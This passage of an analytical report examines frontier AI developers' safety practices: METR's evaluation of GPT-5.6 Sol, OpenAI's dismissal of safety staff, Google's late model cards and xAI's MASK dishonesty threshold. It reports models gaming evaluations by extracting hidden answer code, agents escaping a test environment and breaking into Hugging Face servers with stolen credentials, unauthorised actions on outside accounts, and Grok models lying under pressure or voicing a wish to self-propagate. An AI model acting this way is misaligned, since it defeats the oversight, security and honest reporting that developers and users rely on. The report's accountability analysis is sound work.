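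Even with this access, METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of its estimates robust. Relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, it concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

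METR also warned against treating its report as formal oversight. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, as they had for METR's evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

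More days with a finished model would not remove these limits. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaves less, METR will need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to tell whether training improved the model's behaviour or taught it to hide its misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore favours assessing a whole company periodically over assessing one model at release. METR tried this early in the year, with access to the most capable internal models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

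In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

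In a letter of 9 September, U.S. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the audit's terms, provided data on only one week of the agents' operation and limited other access. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that, for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

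METR and Redwood also had three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models internally. They found weaknesses in the older version they examined. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the version in use, but METR has not evaluated that claim. The UK AI Security Institute and a company called Irregular were also testing OpenAI's models, and both reported incidents, according to an oversight letter to OpenAI from the U.S. House of Representatives. During the institute's cybersecurity tests, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol twice took unauthorised actions involving real outside accounts.

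### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, as relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

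OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct to *Fortune* but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It has not published details or evidence.

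The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter and individual posts. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, they denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns to *The Information*, a technology news site, about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra, its newest model. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

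Wang's account does not involve METR. OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her the access for recruiting work, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never did. Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI models can still be monitored, believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

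Later reports gave some of OpenAI's side. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. On 22 October the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report summarised by EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), named Greenblatt as an outside contact. He had investigated the Hugging Face hack on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear. OpenAI did not approve of Signal for work but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

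OpenAI had reason to worry about protecting its secrets. Police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room, and the claim that Western developers' hands are safer depends on their keeping their technology from thieves. METR also thinks it reasonable for developers to check that outside reports contain no confidential material. If the researchers passed model designs to someone without permission to see them, most companies would have dismissed them. The disappearing messages make it harder to establish whether they did, and may also have destroyed the best evidence in their favour.

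But if OpenAI objected to how openly Korbak spoke to METR, it dismissed him for helping an auditor it had invited in. His account is first-hand, given under his own name, and consistent with the *Journal*'s first report. OpenAI has answered his account only in general terms. Contact with outside safety researchers very probably played some part in the dismissals, but the public cannot tell whether that contact broke a reasonable rule.

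The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work, since in November it named METR as one of four evaluators that would work inside the company. The effect on OpenAI's remaining safety staff is harder to see from outside. Wang wrote that the clear message to them was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

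## Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the spring of 2025, Google took 22 days to publish the first model card for its new flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI had taken 87 days to publish GPT-4o's system card. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking its word. Google and its critics agree on the dates but disagree about whether an "experimental" model counts as released, and about how much Google had promised to tell the public about outside testing.

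### From the release to the letter

Most of the dates below come from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a chronology by PauseAI, which campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI. The rest come from press reports and Google's documents.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google opens Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to anyone, free, with no safety report |
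| 2 April | 8 | Google tells *Fortune* that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google tells TechCrunch that it has published no card because the release is "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | Google launches a "Preview" version, essentially the same model, with a short card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds a 17-page document on its safety tests |
| 17 June | 84 | Google dates its full technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models |
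| 29 August | 157 | The lawmakers' letter appears |

The card of 16 April was six pages long by *Fortune*'s count and eight by *TIME*'s, and only a brief section covered safety tests. In the document it added on 28 April, Google described specific tests and concluded that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. By then, people had been using the model for nearly five weeks.

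Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the first card "meager". He thought the missing results suggested that Google had released the model before it finished testing, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). But Google had already said, in its statement of 2 April, that it had run its internal tests, including "assurance evaluations", before the release.

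No public evidence settles whether Google's account is right. If it is, Google had the results on 25 March and kept them to itself for up to 34 days. That would be a failure of reporting rather than testing, which is much less worrying. But at the time the public had only Google's word for it, and the report was supposed to provide better evidence.

### Whether an experiment is a release

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the delay to TechCrunch by saying that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, improves them using feedback, and publishes a card when the model goes into production. By then, however, Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its Gemini service's hundreds of millions of free users. It announced on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", TIME reported.

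Doshi's distinction does not appear in Google's 2023 White House pledges, which promise reports on "public releases" with no exception for experiments or previews. Google could hardly argue that the model was too weak to be covered, since it was advertising that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Under the White House text, the reports are meant to help users understand the known abilities and limits of the systems they use. The people who tried the model on 26 March were users, whatever Google called the version.

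Google's better defence, which it seems not to have made, is that the pledge set no deadline. The general principles that open the White House document make it fairly plain that test results were meant to be published before release. They describe a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and list publishing the test results as part of that duty. But these principles are an introduction, not one of the eight numbered pledges. Google therefore defeated the purpose of its White House promise without clearly violating its wording.

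Under the "experimental" reading, a card is due at the production launch, so the public may also get a model that never has a card if that launch never comes. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index kept by the division that develops Gemini, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro. A footnote explains that Google released that model only as an experimental one.

Google applied a similar rule to its longer reports. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised one detailed technical report per model family, after the family became generally available. Bankston worried that this might leave out versions Google later fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

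### What Google said about outside testers

Google's position is weaker under the Seoul commitments of 2024. They too include a promise to report publicly on models' abilities and limitations, again with no deadline. But paragraph VIII of the UK government's text contains a separate promise to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing a model's risks. Because of the words "if at all", a company that used no outside testers could keep this promise with one sentence saying so.

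When reporters asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, its statement did not address the question, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The model card of 16 April did not mention outside testing. The update of 28 April referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them. According to PauseAI, the technical reports that followed by the end of June did not name them either, or indicate whether any government had been involved.

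Paragraph VIII has no deadline either, but I don't think the phrase "third-party external testers" explains "how", as the paragraph requires, because a reader learns only that such testers existed. Google also can't easily claim commercial secrecy. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold sensitive information about how they carry out their other commitments, but Google gave several of the testers' names to TIME that August, and no harm seems to have followed.

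This is therefore the clearest breach in the episode. Google would not say whether the model had outside testers before its launch, and that question doesn't depend on what counts as a release.

### The lawmakers' letter

That summer, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Sixty politicians had signed it by 29 August, and the current list has three more. They came from the Westminster Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask for signatures, so the list shows political concern but adds no new evidence.

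The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had picked Google partly because DeepMind is headquartered in London. He was also concerned about other companies.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. In April the company had called any suggestion that it had gone back on them "inaccurate". This time it also named four outside testers to TIME: the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It added that the institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March.

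### Why the date of access matters

The institute is a British government body that has tested leading models since November 2023. If it gets a model before launch, it can warn the company while the company can still hold the model back. Testing after launch is still useful, because Gemini runs on Google's own servers, and Google can add a filter or withdraw the model if a tester finds a serious flaw. But by then, anyone who wants to misuse the model will have had access to it.

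Google told TIME that the institute's checks were "part of our development process". That description fits Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly, because the institute began its checks after Google had released the model to the public.

Still, the late access broke no explicit term of the Seoul commitments. In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside results "as appropriate". The text gives independent evaluators and "home governments" as examples of sources for these results. It defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I.

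Some of Google's critics went further and inferred that no outsider had access to the model before its release. Google's April statement, which specified only internal tests, is consistent with this. However, the company has not said when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis started their work, so the inference is plausible but unconfirmed.

In July 2026 Hassabis called for an American watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Such a watchdog would have to see models before their release, and Google had not given the British institute that access to Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier.

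### How much the breach matters

In an online discussion of the letter, one close observer of AI companies' safety practices first objected that Google might not have broken any commitment, because its promise to report included no deadline. After others pointed to the paragraph on outside testers, the observer agreed that Google had not fully complied, but doubted that these particular commitments mattered much. The observer also ranked Google third or better among developers at publishing test results, with Meta and xAI far behind.

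This view has considerable merit. A list of testers does not make a model safer, and nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone. Google's rivals had similar lapses. TIME found that OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, a tool it launched in February 2025. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and xAI had still published none for Grok 4 by the end of August.

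But the promise was also easy to keep. Naming four testers takes no computing power and probably not a day of delay, yet Google did it only after five months and a letter from politicians. A company that neglects an easy promise while hurrying to get a model out "asap" gives the public some reason to doubt that it would keep a harder one. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compared companies' reports on biological and chemical risks that July, rated Google's level of detail moderate and Anthropic's high.

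### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google faced the same question in a different form on 12 February 2026, when it upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini uses far more computing power on each answer. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, verified by the foundation that runs the test. Gemini 3 Pro, its flagship model at the time, had scored 31.1%.

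That comparison slightly overstates the upgrade, because it sets an expensive mode against an ordinary one. The earlier version of Deep Think had reached 45.1%, at about a hundred times Gemini 3 Pro's cost, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Even so, the score had nearly doubled in three months.

Google's safety framework at the time required new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Yet Google released the upgrade with benchmark results and no safety results. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published any new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied.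 When the group asked again, Google added that its additional evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

On 19 February, a week after the upgrade, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. TheZvi wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the upgraded Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model's score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think is consistent with this. Google's first answer was therefore wrong, and for a week its paying subscribers had been using an unannounced model while Google pointed to tests of the previous one.

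Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google before this came out. He argued that a model's abilities now depend on how much computing power it uses on a question, and that outsiders could already exceed Deep Think's performance by building their own systems around existing models. He therefore thought companies should test a model with large amounts of computing power from the start, so that a mode like Deep Think would add little new risk. TheZvi replied that if outsiders could match the mode, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way at its launch, and if they couldn't, the mode needed its own tests. Brown's argument is a good one about modes in general, but it became a much weaker defence of Google once the underlying model proved to be new.

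Google also corrected its first statement. According to TheZvi, its final position was that the framework did not strictly require new tests, but that it had run some anyway and would share them soon. It is hard to see how a rise in score from 45.1% to 84.6% was not "a material increase in performance". If Google did run the tests before the launch, it followed the rule while denying that the rule applied, and its lapse was in what it told the public. The eventual results were reassuring. Gemini 3.1 Pro had crossed no warning levels beyond those Gemini 3 Pro had already crossed, and Deep Think looked no more dangerous once Google allowed for its extra cost.

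Google published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, but its index still has none for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

### Cards for later models

Google has published model cards promptly for its main models since the letter. It released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Kellogg (2025) discussed the model's card on social media the same day. Google also published a separate report on the tests that its framework requires. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. This met part of the lawmakers' request.

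The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the same day as the model but contained only a summary of the tests for severe risks. TheZvi thought this was better than nothing but still "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be the most capable in the world.

Gemini 4 Argon had the fullest report. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model on 30 September 2026 and said it would roll out soon. Google opened it to everyone on 13 October, the date on its model card. The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described the company's approach to the model's safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October 2026, runs to more than 90 pages. It has sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and on whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately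 did badly.

Each date in Google's index of model cards is the date of the card's latest update. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, so it does not show that a card appeared on 16 April, after three weeks without one. Other accounts confirm that the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared on the day of each model's release.

Gemini 3 Pro is the best evidence that Google changed its habits by choice, since it came out before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. By Gemini 4, Google had a legal duty to follow its own framework. The Deep Think upgrade also came after the law took effect, yet it was the only one of the four releases for which Google published no safety results on the day of release.

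## xAI's missed deadlines and the threshold it did not apply

Google took 22 days to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That summer, Elon Musk's company xAI took about six weeks to publish one on its Grok 4 model. xAI seems to have published no safety report for any earlier Grok model.

xAI had promised less than Google or OpenAI. It was not one of the companies at the White House in 2023, so its obligations came from the Seoul commitments and from a safety framework it wrote itself. But that framework contained a rule that any outsider could check, a number that a model had to stay under before xAI could release it. Within a week xAI had released a model that was well over.

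### A draft in February and a deadline in May

News reports often merge two xAI deadlines. Like every original signatory in Seoul, xAI had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and it met that deadline only with a draft. It also set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for an improved version, but did not publish one by then.

xAI (2025) published the draft on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. The eight pages applied only to "future models not currently in development". That left out Grok 3, which xAI released a week later. It apparently left out Grok 4 too, since xAI has since dated the start of that model's training to about September 2024. So for the time being the draft restricted nothing that xAI was about to sell.

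xAI also set no thresholds. In place of each limit it printed "X%" with an example, such as 15% on a virology test on which expert virologists average 22.1%. It promised to choose the real numbers in a later version, and admitted that its plans for preventing loss of control were "not yet fully developed". xAI therefore met the deadline in the Seoul commitments without setting the thresholds they called for.

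In the same draft, xAI said it planned to release an updated version "within three months". On 14 May, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported, citing The Midas Project, that the deadline had passed without an update. Çelebi placed the draft at the "AI Seoul Summit in February", as did the TechCrunch article quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, but the Seoul summit was in May 2024. Gallagher later described the finished framework as six months past xAI's "self-imposed deadline for the Seoul Commitments", which conflates the two dates.

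xAI published the finished framework on 20 August 2025, 102 days after its own deadline and a little over six months after the Seoul deadline. On a strict reading, the May lapse might be excusable, because xAI said only that it "planned" to publish. The Seoul lapse is harder to excuse, because the draft put off every threshold to the next version, so until August xAI had no framework of the kind it had promised governments.

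### Grok 4 without a safety report

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that no system card came with it, and xAI did not answer her questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied on X that the company had skipped testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but he was right that the other leading American developers had by then published something about their strongest models.

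The launch already had other problems. The week before Nolan's article, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had apologised. After releasing Grok 4, xAI found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. The company changed the model's instructions and published the changes.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, the same as the framework. (*TIME*, writing about Google at the end of that month, still listed Grok 4 as having no report, and seems to have missed it.) In it xAI named biology as the area of highest concern. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the web version of Grok 4 scored 71%, against 22% for human experts. On finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the version sold to developers scored 47%, against 38% for experts. xAI had responded with filters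 that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons, and it judged the overall risk to be low.

The filters are a sensible response, but xAI tested the versions on sale in August and did not say when it had switched the filters on. Because it published no report at launch, outsiders can't tell whether people had a model with expert-level scores in virology for six weeks without the filters.

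xAI has corrected its own reports at least once. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published that November, the company disclosed that the refusal scores in its earlier cards were wrong. It had described a test in six languages but had scored only the English questions.

### How the honesty limit works

xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for release in the August framework. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and it had to have a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK limit was the framework's only number concerning loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct a system or shut it down.

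MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It is a set of 1,000 questions by a group of researchers that included Hendrycks, and it measures whether a model will contradict what it believes when it has a reason to. Testers take three steps for each question:

1. They put the model in a situation where lying would help it do what someone has asked, and record its answer.
2. They ask about the same fact in a separate, neutral conversation to find out what the model believes.
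3. They compare the two. If the model's belief is consistent and its answer explicitly contradicts it, they count a lie.

Suppose a tester tells a model to act as press officer for a company that has just recalled a product, and a journalist asks whether there has been a recall. The model denies it. This counts as one lie, because the model confirms the recall every time it is asked plainly.

The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions, and the honesty score is one minus that rate. A model that lies on 490 of the 1,000 questions has a dishonesty rate of 49% and an honesty score of 51%. Evasive answers and false answers on matters where the model has no settled belief do not count as lies, so both raise the honesty score.

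xAI's limit was therefore generous, since a model could lie under pressure on 499 questions in 1,000 and still pass. It was also narrow. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post from about two weeks after the framework came out, a critic argued that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That seems a little too strong, because people who supervise an AI system depend on what it tells them. But a model could be scrupulous about product recalls and still resist being switched off. The February draft had also suggested limits on a model's taste for power and its resistance to correction, and xAI dropped both from the final text. When the critic republished the post a week later, xAI had not replied.

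xAI loosened the wording in other places as well. In the draft, safeguards counted as adequate only if the model stayed within the thresholds. In the August version, the safeguards that a model needs "may depend" on its scores. Both versions allow that, for some types of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies.

### The score of 71.9%

Six days after the framework, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). It reports that Grok Code Fast 1, a fast coding model, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. Grok 4's rate was 43%.

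On a plain reading of the framework, xAI could not release this model, but it already had. xAI wrote in its launch post that it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic", so programmers were using it around the time the company announced the limit.

In the card, xAI said that it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It concluded that the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". xAI did not mention the limit.

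The framework has no exception for coding models. Its clause on benefits and risks might have allowed one, but xAI didn't invoke the clause or weigh any benefits against the score. xAI's explanation also conflicts with what it wrote a few pages earlier in the card, that it had run most of the tests it used for Grok 4, including MASK, because people could use the coding model for general chat. xAI ran the test because of possible general use, then discounted the result because it didn't consider that use likely enough.

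The release probably put nobody in great danger. xAI ran MASK without the tools that the model uses to write code, so the score may not reflect how the model behaves in use. The model was also weaker than Grok 4, solving 22.5% of a set of hacking challenges against Grok 4's 43%. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. A programmer who hands over a long task also relies on the agent to report whether the program works, so habitual false reports would be harmful.

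However serious the danger, this lapse is among the best documented by any Western developer, because xAI itself published both the rule and the score that violated it within a week of each other.

It may have happened again a month later with Grok 4 Fast. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its catalogue of models for business customers, gives the model's dishonesty rate as 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) rated the overall risk as low. If Microsoft's figure is right, the version without reasoning was also over the limit. The explanation about coding would not cover this case, because Grok 4 Fast was a general-purpose model.

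### Under the limit by one point

In November 2025 xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, the version that reasons first, and 46% for the version that answers directly. Both met xAI's threshold. Gallagher calls the 49% an "honesty rate", but xAI's card gives it as the rate of dishonesty. An honesty rate of 49% would mean a dishonesty rate of 51%, which would be another breach.

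Grok 4.1 passed by less than the test's margin of error. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three points either way, so a fresh set of questions could easily have put the model over the threshold. Grok 4.1 was also somewhat more dishonest than Grok 4, although xAI wrote that training the new model to be honest had reduced its lying, presumably compared with the same model before that training.

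After Grok 4.1, xAI changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, gives 27% on "a modified version" of MASK without describing the modification. By the summer the company was using a version that it calls MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 1.90% on it. (SpaceXAI is a trading name that xAI has adopted.)

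| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

The case for the rectified test is reasonable, since the press officer in the example above is playing a part on instruction, and many people would not call that lying. But a fall from 49% to under 2% across three versions of a test doesn't show how much more honest the models became. xAI could have shown that by scoring one model on both the original and the rectified version. On the same version of the test, Grok 4.6 did slightly worse than Grok 4.5, which scored 0.67%.

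The April card was more thorough than its predecessors in some respects. xAI had given outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to probe for deception and scheming, but did not name them or report their findings. It also published some unflattering results, including that Grok expressed a wish to modify and propagate itself when asked what it would do without duties or constraints. Other results got worse, and the card did not comment on this. Attackers who hid instructions in the material Grok was working on succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 5% for Grok 4.1 Thinking on the same benchmark. The April card omits the earlier figure, so readers have to find the old card to notice the change.

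### A framework without numbers

At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) reissued its framework to comply with California's SB 53. It kept the MASK limit, the 1-in-20 limit and the clause on benefits and risks. From January the law required xAI to follow the reissued framework, so another release like Grok Code Fast 1 would have exposed the company to a fine.

Six months later, on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) put into effect a new framework that contains no MASK threshold or any other numerical threshold. Under it, xAI will proceed with a model if it determines that the risks are "acceptable" after considering test results, safeguards and a margin of safety. xAI did not explain in the framework why it removed the numbers, though it may have published elsewhere the justification that SB 53 requires.

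In other ways the June version is better. It covers model development as well as release, adds large-scale manipulation to the list of risks, and drops the clause that let benefits outweigh a bad result. xAI also now makes its risk assessment a precondition for public release. It says it modelled the text on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for measurable tiers of risk. The framework refers to such tiers but doesn't set them out. They may exist in a fuller document that xAI has not published.

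That makes xAI's latest assurances hard to check. In August SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, and cited the June framework for their definitions, but that framework does not publicly define any. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the average for human experts, and readers can't tell what score would have been too high.

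Because xAI published a numerical threshold in 2025, anyone could catch it breaking its own rule. Under the June text, nobody outside the company could detect the same breach, even though the law now binds xAI more tightly.

Grok 4.7 followed in September 2026. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) described the release as improving safety and the handling of long tasks.

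### The missing safety team

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade developers on their safety practice, gave xAI a failing grade in July 2026, the most severe outside judgement of the company. The panel found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no continuing work on the risk that AI could threaten human survival. It also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release, which made the thresholds effectively non-binding. xAI had published no tests of whether its models could automate AI research, an ability that several rivals treat as among the most dangerous.

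The finding about thresholds fits Grok Code Fast 1 exactly. The finding about staff needs more caution, because the panel worked from public material and a questionnaire that five companies returned but xAI did not. xAI has at least some safety staff, since somebody there writes the model cards, runs the tests and builds the filters. It could easily have used the questionnaire to say how many it has and what they do.

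The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the new framework took effect. The June framework would address part of the criticism because it makes release depend on a risk assessment, but the panel would still have no thresholds to review.

### Whether "Western" describes a standard of care

The safer-hands claim is about Western developers in general, and xAI is a significant one. SpaceXAI reports that in August 2026 Grok 4.6 came second to Anthropic's Opus 5 on a benchmark of professional office work, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of reproducing and exploiting known software flaws, Grok 4.6 was within four points of GPT-5.6 Sol.

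Someone who believes the claim could reply that they meant Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that one careless company doesn't make the others careless. That is fair, but then the claim is about three companies, and being Western no longer explains why they would be safer. The policies that people defend with the claim do not single out those three. Export controls on chips protect xAI's lead over Chinese developers as much as Anthropic's, and the relief from state laws that OpenAI sought in 2025 would have covered xAI too. An average is also the wrong measure for some risks. A person who wants help with a weapon will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards, however strict the others are.

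The evidence about xAI concerns late documents, a missing report and a benchmark of doubtful relevance, and none of it links a Grok model to a catastrophe. xAI's reporting has also improved since 2025, and the company now routinely publishes model cards.

Still, the case differs from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o. OpenAI had a procedure and rushed it to meet a launch date, whereas xAI had hardly any procedure to rush. xAI missed its own deadline for a nine-page document by more than three months, and none of the reports suggests that a rival's launch was the reason. A longer lead over China would have given xAI more time, but it does not seem to have been short of time.

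In the draft and both 2025 frameworks, xAI's stated goal was security good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its models. That was a low goal, since the thief in Aschenbrenner's account is a state. The June 2026 framework adds state-sponsored attackers to the threats xAI will plan for, but the company does not publish its detailed security goal.

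## OpenAI's rewritten framework, and similar changes at Google DeepMind and Meta

xAI dropped the numbers from its safety framework in June 2026. OpenAI had rewritten its own framework more than a year earlier, and because both versions are public, anyone can see which promises it changed. OpenAI then had to apply the new wording to two difficult cases, a coding model in February 2026 and a much stronger model, Astra, that August.

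OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was in force when the company rushed its tests of GPT-4o. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

### What OpenAI changed

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that can block a release | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | Weaker |
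| Condition for release | Every risk scores medium or lower with safeguards on | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Better method, vaguer standard |
| Condition for further development | Every risk scores high or lower with safeguards on | At the Critical level, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Much the same |
| When OpenAI tests | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before release, and during training if forecasts suggest a severe risk | Weaker |
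| Outside checks | Independent auditors review the scores, as often as OpenAI chooses | Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | Weaker |
| Emergency drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | "Deprioritized" | Weaker |
| Models that act against their developers | One sentence, for critical models only | Specific safeguards, including for use inside OpenAI | Stronger |
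| Rivals' conduct | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under certain conditions | Weaker |

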